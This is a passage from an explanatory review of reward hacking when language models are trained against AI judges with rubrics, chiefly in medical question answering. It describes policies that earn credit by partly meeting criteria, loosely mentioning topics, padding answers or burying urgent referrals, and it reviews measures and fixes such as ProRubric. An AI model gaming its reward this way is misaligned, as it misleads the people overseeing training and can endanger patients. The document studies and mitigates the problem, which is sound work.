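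Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to separate what the policy had learned from what it had got away with. Their exploitation rate looks only at criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. It is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,U}{\sum w\,N}$$

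Here $w$ is the weight of a criterion, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt.

In an invented example, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can use ibuprofen for a sore knee. The policy answers at step 100 and again at step 125.

| Criterion | Weight | Credited at step 100 | Credited at step 125 | Panel members who reject it at step 125 |
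|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding | 5 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol and gives a maximum daily dose | 4 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Says to get urgent help for black stools or vomiting blood | 5 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Says to tell the clinic that manages his warfarin | 3 | No | Yes | 2 |
| Asks about kidney disease | 2 | Yes | No | 3 |

The new credits have a total weight of 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The whole panel rejects only the paracetamol criterion, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes the measure cautious, since the rate would be 7/12, or 58%, if two rejections were enough.

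In medicine, the exploitation rate under the weak judge rose from 39% at the first measurement to 65% late in training. Under the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. This is close to the one-sixth estimated above for that judge before training, so the strong judge seems to have remained about as reliable as it was before. On science questions, the rate similarly rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and ranged from 19% to 28% under the strong one.

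The 65% leaves out everything the policy had already learned, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the policy's points were undeserved. It can also rise because the policy has fewer correct gains left to make. Some criteria go from refused to credited by chance, because the policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint. But chance cannot explain the whole increase, because it also affects the run with the strong judge, where the rate did not rise.

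On the panel's scale from 0 to 1, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, although most of the real improvement came in the first half of training.

Larger policies were just as prone to exploiting the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with that judge on models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. These scored higher with the panel than the smaller model did, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

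HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1 on a fixed set of 1,000 conversations, served as an outside check. The untrained policy scored 21.4%. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. (The paper reports a 25% loss, but its scores give 19%.) With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. The decline under the weak judge is small, and each setting had only one training run, so another run might show a larger decline or none. The final difference between the two judges, nearly 4 points, is harder to attribute to chance.

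### What the judges wrongly accept

The four main runs produced 53,447 wrong credits, which Mahmoud and colleagues sorted into three broad types. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 34.6%, the judge treated something the answer implied as if it were stated. In 29.4%, the judge gave credit for a related concept or for merely being on the right topic.

The table divides these types further and gives a medical example of each. The examples are invented, except for the criterion on plasma volume, which comes from the rubrics.

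| What the judge overlooks | Share of wrong credits | Criterion | Answer that it might credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the criterion is missing | 32.9% | Suggests paracetamol and gives a maximum daily dose | "Paracetamol is the safer choice for your knee." |
| The answer lists too few items | 3.1% | Lists at least three warning signs of meningitis | Names fever and a stiff neck |
| The answer never makes the claim | 17.9% | Tells the parents to take a newborn with a fever to hospital | "Fever can be serious in the first weeks of life." |
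| The reason or qualification is missing | 16.6% | Advises against ibuprofen late in pregnancy because it can harm the baby's circulation | "Avoid ibuprofen late in pregnancy." |
| The answer gives a different, related concept | 8.3% | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy and dilutes the blood | Explains anaemia in pregnancy as a lack of iron |
| Only the topic matches | 21.1% | Says to stop metformin before a contrast scan if kidney function is poor | "Your kidneys and your metformin both matter before a scan." |

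Some of these wrong credits matter more to patients than others. A physician might accept the answer about ibuprofen in pregnancy, because the advice is right even without the reason. The answer about the newborn is much worse, because it says that fever can be serious at that age but not what to do next. A doctor would know the next step, and an AI judge can fill it in, but the parents may not know it, and the criterion was meant to make sure they were told.

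These errors follow patterns that work across prompts, unlike the false accepts in the leaky code tests. A policy can learn to answer almost any medical question by mentioning the topic of a likely criterion or giving only the easy half of a two-part recommendation. This would explain why wrong credits kept growing here.

The proportions of the types of failure hardly changed between the two judges, between medicine and science, or over the course of training. The authors take this as a sign of a general weakness in marking against rubrics, but it may partly reflect how they sorted the cases. GPT-5.4, itself a member of the panel, read each case and wrote one sentence on why the judge had failed, and a smaller model assigned the sentence to a type. The instructions told GPT-5.4 to leave out all medical content and assumed that the training judge was at fault. This would tend to make cases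 look alike, and it puts answers that omit a dose in the same category as answers that omit a courtesy.

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a problem with loose matching in training for diagnosis. The AI judge compared the policy's proposed diagnoses with the known one, and it favoured vague descriptions that fit many diseases. Policies also learned to add rare diseases to every case, which raised the chance of a match. The researchers then had the judge compare each proposal with the similar but wrong diagnoses considered in the original case. A proposal that matches most of those is too vague to guide treatment.

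### How well the panel stands in for medical experts

The accuracy of the exploitation rate depends on the panel being right when it overrules the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this using medical experts' verdicts of "passed" or "failed" on about 3,200 criteria for 100 medical prompts. They measured agreement with the experts by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts and is 100 when agreement is perfect. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with the share of the experts' verdicts of that kind that it matches.

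GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and the panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5. Individual panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Other studies report roughly the same level of agreement between human graders, so the panel is a reasonable substitute for a single expert marking criteria.

But the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did about as well as the panel and slightly better than GPT-5.4. When two graders disagree on a pass-or-fail criterion, exactly one matches the expert, so two equally accurate graders are each right in half of their disagreements. The test therefore gives little reason to trust the panel over GPT-OSS-120B where they disagree, and some of the 15% to 21% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The panel has a clearer advantage over GPT-4o-mini, so the evidence for the rise to 65% is stronger.

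The paper describes its exploitation rates as a conservative lower bound on what human graders would find. Requiring a unanimous verdict does make the panel less likely to reject an answer, but the rates would be a true lower bound only if experts agreed with every unanimous rejection, and they don't. The answers the experts marked were also written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, for other prompts with other rubrics. As the paper acknowledges, this supports the panel's general competence but does not test it on the trained policy's answers.

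Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but this does not show that they are correct, because they could all be making the same mistakes. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), which used a larger set of human marks (9,217 scored answers from 160 clinicians in seven studies), found that leading models used as judges often disagreed with the physicians and with each other. Those models were scoring open-ended clinical reasoning, however, which leaves much more to the judge's discretion than marking one criterion at a time. After further training on a small number of physicians' examples, a 32-billion-parameter model scored answers about as consistently as physicians did.

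### Why four points became a sevenfold difference

The two training judges were only four points apart on the experts' labels. But across the medicine and science training runs combined, the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 with medical experts | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
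| Criteria wrongly credited before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training, medicine | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| HealthBench score at step 450 (21.4% before training) | 27.7% | 31.6% |

Part of the difference existed before training, when the weak judge already gave about twice as many wrong credits as the strong one in medicine and nearly four times as many in science. Macro-F1 obscures this because it also counts false rejects, which a policy usually has less opportunity to exploit. It probably also understates the gap between judges, because experts disagree so often that even an excellent judge could not score close to 100. Every grader except GPT-4o-mini scored about 80, and if that is near the practical ceiling, a score of 76 is further behind than it looks.

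Based on a rough comparison of the counts, training then more than doubled the initial disparity. The experts' test could not have predicted this, because none of its answers came from a model trained to score well with GPT-4o-mini. By the end of training with that judge, the policy's medical answers were about four times as long as at the start, which gives a judge that matches topics loosely many more chances to find something to credit.

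Training against a small judge does not always lead to the same result. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) trained a medical model against an 8-billion-parameter judge, then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mark the same HealthBench answers. The three judges gave different absolute scores, but all of them scored the model higher after training. The paper says this makes it less likely that the gain depends on one judge's quirks, but does not rule out bias in the reward. All three judges could still share a weakness.

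### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge at all. They put the rubric for a prompt into the policy's instructions and let the policy write ten answers. They then measure how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it:

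$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] - \text{mean}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x, C)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy's probability, $x$ the prompt, $C$ the rubric and $y$ an answer written with the rubric in view. Both means are per token. If the average log-probability is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.5 without it, the gap is −0.5, so a typical token is about 39% less probable without the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric.

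The signal works because the policy is already good at following a rubric that it can see. Before training, the panel scored the policy's medical answers at 0.75 when the policy could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Without the rubric, the policy stayed well below 0.75 throughout training. The answers written with the rubric remained good throughout, so the gap compares the policy with a fairly stable target.

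In all four main runs the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judges it levelled off or got worse from mid-training, while the training reward was still rising. For the medical policies with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, the gap was best at the same step where the panel's score peaked. For the 32-billion model, it was best 75 steps before the peak. Stopping where the gap was best would have given a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward.

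These savings are modest and were calculated after the runs had finished. A developer watching a run live would have to decide whether a dip meant the peak had passed or was just noise. Two quantities that both rise for much of training also tend to correlate highly, so the better evidence is that the gap turned at about the right time.

The proof about training records in the previous section implies a more basic limit. The gap depends only on the policy and the text of the rubric, so it would be the same whether or not experts endorsed the judge's credits. It can expose a bad judge only if the policy interprets the criteria more accurately than the judge does, as was apparently the case with GPT-4o-mini. If both make the same mistake about a drug interaction, the gap gives no warning. It also can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept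 closing even though AI judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers (see the next section).

### Trials in which physicians compared a model before and after training

The most direct test would be to train a medical model against an AI judge and have physicians grade its answers from before and after training, without telling them which are which. Several studies come close. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) used GPT-5 rather than clinicians to compare clinical notes. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity and found little difference in factual accuracy. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) asked 15 people to compare a trained model with an untrained one, and they preferred the trained one. But the paper does not describe them as physicians,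 and the reward came from an answer key and formatting rules.

For *TrustMed-RL* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 200 diagnostic processes that an automatic check had accepted. They gave 67% of them at least 4 out of 5 on all three aspects: interpretation of findings, use of evidence, and grounding in the evidence. The other 33% scored below 4 on at least one aspect, though a 3 is not necessarily a rejection. Without physicians' scores for the untrained model, we can't tell from these ratings what training changed.

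*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google trial with the right comparison. The researchers trained Gemini 3.5 Flash to conduct whole consultations with simulated patients, up to 60 turns long, and then submit a diagnosis, a treatment plan and notes. The training judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given the true diagnosis and scored up to 26 aspects of each consultation, grouped under headings such as management or communication. The highest possible reward was 3 points. The model lost 2 points for inventing clinical information and 3 for a contraindicated action, such as prescribing opioids to a patient who conceals an addiction, so one dangerous action could cancel everything else. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, by contrast, every criterion had a positive weight.

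Board-certified physicians then compared the trained and untrained models on 97 clinician-designed cases. For each case, they read both complete consultations in random order, without knowing which model was which. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases and the untrained one in 10.3%. The trained model's largest advantage was in gathering information, where they preferred it in 90.7% of cases. They also preferred its treatment plan in 75.3% and its diagnostic assessment in 66.0%. On the safety of the plan, they saw no difference in 54.6% of cases, preferred the trained model in 42.3% and preferred the untrained one in 3.1%. The models did not differ significantly on invented information, where 77.3% of ratings were tied.

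This is good evidence that training against an AI judge can produce medical consultations that physicians prefer, but not that the judge was accurate. Liévin and colleagues report that their automatic scores correlate with clinicians' judgments but systematically favour the trained model. The scores were also too close to the top of the scale to distinguish between good consultations. On the full set of 299 cases, automatic graders gave the untrained model 4.98 out of 5 for diagnosis and the trained one 5.00, yet physicians often saw a difference.

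In a separate blinded review of 100 cancer cases, oncologists also found that the trained model often asked several questions at once, which can overwhelm a patient who has just heard that they may have cancer. The reward should have discouraged this, because the training judge scored how natural the questioning was, though never on cancer cases.

The trial differs from the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues in too many ways to say why it went better. The judge was a much more capable model, it was given the correct diagnosis, and the reward penalised dangerous mistakes heavily. Training was also short, and Liévin and colleagues leave open how much longer it could safely continue with such a judge. Physicians compared only the untrained model with the final one, so their comparison cannot show whether an earlier checkpoint would have been even better. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini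 would have passed the same kind of test on HealthBench, scoring 27.7% at the end of training against 21.4% before it, although it had been getting worse since step 200.

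## Medicine: answers that satisfy more of the rubric and are judged worse overall

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong training judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose and the judge's wrong credits did not increase. But when the three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's without a rubric, they mostly preferred the original model's.

### The same three judges with and without the rubric

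Mahmoud and colleagues made this comparison on 500 medical prompts, using the policy from the end of training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those (70%) the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

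In the comparison without a rubric, each judge also rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

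The training rubrics mainly rewarded completeness. An AI classifier sorted their 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% of the weight depended on the answer being free of errors or leaving something out. It is much easier for a rubric writer to list the facts a good answer should contain than every way it might mislead.

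During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where the share rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share rose only from 21.1% to 33.7% on criteria for specific medical statements, which carried about half of the total weight.

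The answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which makes the lower mark for factual correctness harder to interpret. The judges were instructed to count false claims and give the lowest mark to any answer with five or more. A longer answer can contain more false claims even if the same share of its claims is true, and a claim-by-claim analysis suggests that this happened. Answers to a prompt that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). So the policy may not have become less knowledgeable, although a patient could act on any of the additional false claims.

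The reversal was milder on HealthBench conversations. The overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, of which 76.1% by weight reward inclusion. But the judges that gave these ratings saw no criteria, and the same trained model answered both sets of prompts. Length is a simpler explanation, because answers became 1.7 times as long on HealthBench and 2.8 times as long on the other prompts.

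A verdict reached without a rubric is not necessarily better than one reached with it. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) found that leading models met 87.5% to 100% of the criteria on format and style but only 28.5% to 44.8% of those on reasoning and safety. The paper predicts that a judge comparing whole answers would find them all fluent and miss the omissions. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to treat either of the panel's two verdicts as the truth.

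### A rising HealthBench score and a falling one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reproduces the reversal with different models and offers another explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in three runs of 300 steps each, on medical prompts from *RubricHub* (2026), which Mahmoud and colleagues also used. The training judge, Doubao-mini, marked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted sum of these marks.

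Another AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the policy on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on each conversation's own criteria. Appropriateness uses only the 34 consensus criteria. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria and the same judge applied them, so the opposite changes in the two scores come from the content of the criteria. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5.

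The researchers repeated the runs, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps. Most of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when it dropped from 55.8 to 35.9, and it ended at 23.8. A developer who checked only the final checkpoint, or only coverage, would not have seen this early drop.

One user in the consensus set writes only "My baby has a fever," and the trained policy replies with 10,890 characters. Two physician-written criteria apply: the answer should recommend care with enough urgency and without burying the referral in text, and it should ask for the missing details or explain what to do in the likely scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked both as unmet.

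The evidence for a decline is much stronger than the evidence for its exact size. No physicians read the trained policy's answers. The researchers did test DeepSeek-V4-Pro on HealthBench's existing physician marks, and it agreed with physicians almost as well as the average physician did (balanced F1 of 0.62 versus 0.65), but the answers in that test did not come from the trained policy. The size of the decline also depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.6-luna scored appropriateness at 33.7 before training and 14.4 after, while Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, scored it at 78.0 and 69.8. Physicians themselves disagreed about emergency referrals in 25.8% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed.

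AI judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers. The researchers showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and counted only the pairs where the verdict was the same both times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 65.7% of these pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%.

### How an answer without the emergency referral can win

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the loss to the weighted sum, in which meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. In an invented example, a 58-year-old man writes that he has had chest pressure for 40 minutes and that it is spreading to his left arm. One answer is short and urgent, while the other is long and informative but never tells him to call an ambulance.

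| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Says that this could be a heart attack | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Names two less serious causes | 4 | No | Yes |
| Describes the tests a hospital would do | 4 | No | Yes |
| Lists risk factors such as smoking | 3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests changes to diet and exercise | 3 | No | Yes |
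| Recommends a follow-up with his doctor | 3 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | **35 points** | **18/35 = 0.51** | **25/35 = 0.71** |

The judge marks every criterion correctly, but the answer that might lead to the man's death gets the higher reward. The short answer would get the higher reward only if the referral weighed more than 17 points, the combined weight of the five criteria that answer skips. Real rubrics rarely give one criterion so much influence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reproduces a 32-criterion rubric for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The criteria have a total weight of 233, and the one on urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, about 4% of the total. In one version of the reward that Gunjal and colleagues tested, an essential criterion counted 1.0 and an optional one 0.3, so four optional details outweighed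 one essential point.

### Editing answers to see what the reward pays for

A developer can look for this weakness before training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that imitate what trained policies do, and had the training judge score them again. On a scale of 0 to 100, the weighted sum changed as follows:

| Edit | Average change in reward |
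|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 |
| Mention only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

Rephrasing alone moved the reward by about a point, so the small changes for the needless test and the deleted recommendation are no larger than noise. Naming an item clearly raised the reward. If the effects add up, an answer that drops its key recommendation and names one more item gains about 6 points. In a related test on 300 training prompts, adding correct and relevant material that no criterion had asked for raised the reward by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming an item.

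The test takes little compute because it needs no training run. Someone has to decide which recommendation is key and which medical test is needless, though, and difficult cases would need a physician. The test also covers only the edits the developer thinks of, and the policy can find others.

### Criteria that must hold together

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, keeps the criteria's requirements but no longer pays for each one separately. Before training, an AI model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go next. A group counts only if the answer satisfies every criterion in it:

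$$R = \frac{1}{W} \sum_k W_k\, h_k, \quad \text{where } h_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. For a criterion that describes bad behaviour, complying means avoiding that behaviour. $h_k$ is 1 if the answer complies with every criterion in the group and 0 otherwise. The group's weight $W_k$ is the sum of the absolute values of its criteria's weights, and $W$ is the total weight of all groups.

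Grouping the criteria changes which improvements are worth making. If the policy meets the criteria independently, the gain from meeting one more often is proportional to the probability that it meets all the others in the group. In a group of three, if the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, meeting the third adds an average of 81% of the group's weight. If it meets each of the others only 20% of the time, meeting the third adds 4%, so an easy criterion adds almost nothing when the policy usually misses the rest of its group.

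In the chest pain example, the ambulance and the possible heart attack could form an emergency group (15 points). The other causes, the tests and the risk factors could form a second group (11), and the lifestyle advice, the follow-up and the plain language a third (9). The short answer now earns 15/35, or 0.43, and the long one earns 20/35, or 0.57. The gap is smaller than before, but the long answer still scores higher because the reward still adds up the groups.

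ProRubric therefore ends the description of each group with a failure clause, a condition that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. If the clause for the advice group covers advice that could lead the patient to delay urgent care, the long answer loses those 9 points as well and its score drops to 0.31, below that of the short one. In training, the judge reads each group's description and failure clause together and returns one verdict.

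For the car accident, ProRubric turned the 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests (36) and communication (20). An answer that failed only the emergency group would still earn 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a stricter rule for evaluation, giving zero to any answer with a safety-critical error.

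The editing test gives mixed results for ProRubric's reward. Adding a needless high-risk test now lowers the score by 5.8 points, and naming an item raises it by only 2.2 instead of 7.3. But deleting the key recommendation also lowers it by only 2.2, so an answer could still make up for the deletion by naming one item.

### What restored the lost appropriateness

The researchers compared ProRubric with other changes to the same medical training. All scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and all except the untrained model's are averages over three runs.

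| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Original criteria in groups, word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
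| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

ProRubric reached 36.8, well above the weighted sum but 17.3 points below the untrained model. The researchers regard this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that fail most of the detailed criteria. AI judges without a rubric disagree about which model is better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric policy to the untrained model in about two-thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

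Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter and barely helped. The researchers conclude that length is not the cause, but the shortened answers, at 6,800 characters, were still more than twice the original length. Every trained policy in the table with a score near 50 wrote fewer than 5,000 characters, so answers much shorter than 6,800 characters might still do better. Content clearly matters too, because ProRubric won 83% of decided comparisons with the weighted sum when both were limited to 2,048 tokens. Rubric training also doesn't always lengthen answers. After training with the rubric method of *Health-SCORE* (2026), answers averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model, although the paper cautions that short answers can also exploit shortcuts.

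The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and deducted a point for needless tests. In the chest pain example, tripling the referral to 30 points would be enough for the short answer to score higher. But a long answer that mentions the ambulance in its last paragraph meets every criterion and gets full marks whatever the weights are. This may be why reweighting did not help, since trained policies often bury the crucial advice instead of omitting it.

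A KL penalty lowers the policy's reward as its behaviour moves away from the original model's. With the weighted sum, a strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness but left only 1.8 points of the gain in coverage. A weaker penalty combined with ProRubric looks more useful, because it kept nearly half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and lost 6 points of appropriateness instead of 17.

The simplest change, having the judge read the original list and give the answer one overall score from 1 to 10, did as well as ProRubric. The variant that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues used the same kind of scoring. ProRubric beat its version without failure clauses by 2.3 points, which is also within the variation between runs, so this experiment gives little evidence that the clauses are necessary.

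A separate experiment by the Korean company NAVER also supports using a single overall score. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), its researchers trained a medical model for 200 steps with each kind of reward, using Gemma-4-31B-IT as the training judge. GPT-5-mini then graded the answers on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. The model trained on the weighted sum scored 56.19, and the one trained on overall scores 50.50. When the researchers adjusted for length, the weighted-sum model scored 3.82 and the overall-score model 31.94. The weighted-sum model's answers were about twice as long and met 89.6% of the positive training criteria, compared with 72.9% for the overall-score model.

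One explanation in the report is that a judge giving an overall score stops raising it when further detail no longer improves the answer, while a summed rubric score rises with each additional criterion met. However, the length adjustment depends on an assumption about how much to penalize extra text, and no physicians compared the answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found no such harm when the rubrics were used only to select training examples. It fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ready-made answers from RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and the HealthBench score to 35.1, about the same as with ProRubric. This policy lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while ProRubric lost almost nothing. The comparison changes the training method as well as the use of the rubric, because the policy copies finished answers instead of learning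 from its own attempts. But it shows that the prompts and rubrics alone don't account for the collapse.

### Missing criteria or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics leave out, mainly penalties for padding, irrelevance and errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of it to summing the criteria. Its cleanest evidence is the run that grouped the original criteria without rewording them or adding requirements. That run recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training with the sum.

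The run with one overall score recovered 10.7 points, but it separates the two explanations less well. A judge that gives one score can take off points for faults that no criterion mentions. The editing test suggests that it did, because a needless high-risk test lowered the score by 4.5 points under overall scoring and by only 1.4 when the judge applied the original criteria in groups. ProRubric's failure clauses also add requirements that the original list may lack.

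Another run in the same paper supports Mahmoud and colleagues. It kept the weighted sum but added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping. Adding the criterion raised appropriateness to 43.1 with ProRubric and to 44.1 with one overall score. The ProRubric researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason not to credit ProRubric with the gain, but the result shows that a missing criterion can matter about as much as the weighted sum.

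Together, the extra criterion and ProRubric recovered about 60% of the loss. The rest of the loss could be due to the lack of better criteria, to scores still being added across groups, or to the training judge misreading criteria. The judge also did not apply the extra criterion well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the judge's refusals to award this criterion to the untrained model's answers and found 52% of them unjustified.

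Results outside medicine also suggest that the weighted sum alone doesn't explain the decline. The researchers trained policies for science, general dialogue and writing in the same way, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them on four general criteria, including relevance and lack of repetition. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, where many criteria require a derivation and naming a concept earns no points, grouping the original criteria recovered little of the lost appropriateness. A sum seems to do the most harm when a policy can earn many points just by mentioning things.

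The two explanations call for different repairs, and both are needed. A developer can add a criterion against burying urgent advice, but if the scores are added up, the policy can still make up the lost points on other criteria. Grouping the criteria limits this, but it can't penalise a fault that neither the criteria nor the failure clauses cover.

Both studies that found the reversal trained fairly small models on AI-written rubrics from the same collection, and AI judges made every comparison. *CLR-voyance* (2026) used a different rubric method, which takes the patient's actual outcome into account, to train an 8-billion-parameter model to support decisions about hospital patients. In blinded comparisons, clinicians working on spine and obesity cases clearly preferred that model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, the model it started from.

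## Law: rewards for legal form, citations and reasoning

A lawyer checking a legal answer looks at more than its text. An AI judge that has only the text can check whether the answer states a rule before applying it, keeps a professional tone and formats its citations correctly. It can also follow the argument from the rule to the conclusion. But it needs other documents to check whether a cited authority exists and supports the point, and whether courts still follow it.

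Suppose an answer cites *Bowers v. Hardwick*, 478 U.S. 186 (1986), for the claim that a state may make consensual sex between men a crime. The citation is in the right form, the case exists, and the US Supreme Court did decide it that way. A lawyer would still reject the answer, because the Court overruled the decision in 2003. A strong AI judge would probably detect this error because the case is famous, but for an obscure case it would need a record of later decisions.

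Developers check legal citations in different ways. For the legal model *Unilaw-R1* (2025), an AI judge scored the legal validity of each answer, including whether the article numbers and wording of cited provisions matched the official texts. A judge that does this from memory may accept an invented article if it sounds right. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, instead look up each cited statute in a database and use an AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, to assess style and whether the statutes support the conclusion.

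Another approach is to give the judge the relevant passages. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built a test of this from 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with ten passages. A good response uses the passage that contains the answer, or declines to answer if none does. Training on general and legal examples, with the lengths of good and bad responses balanced, raised the accuracy of small reward models by up to 25.6 percentage points. AI judges supplied all the labels, so the test does not show whether lawyers would agree with them. A response can also follow its passages faithfully and still get the law wrong, so the researchers label correctness separately.

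### A formula that paid for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested what happens when only the surface of a legal answer counts. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. No AI judge took part. The reward was a formula:

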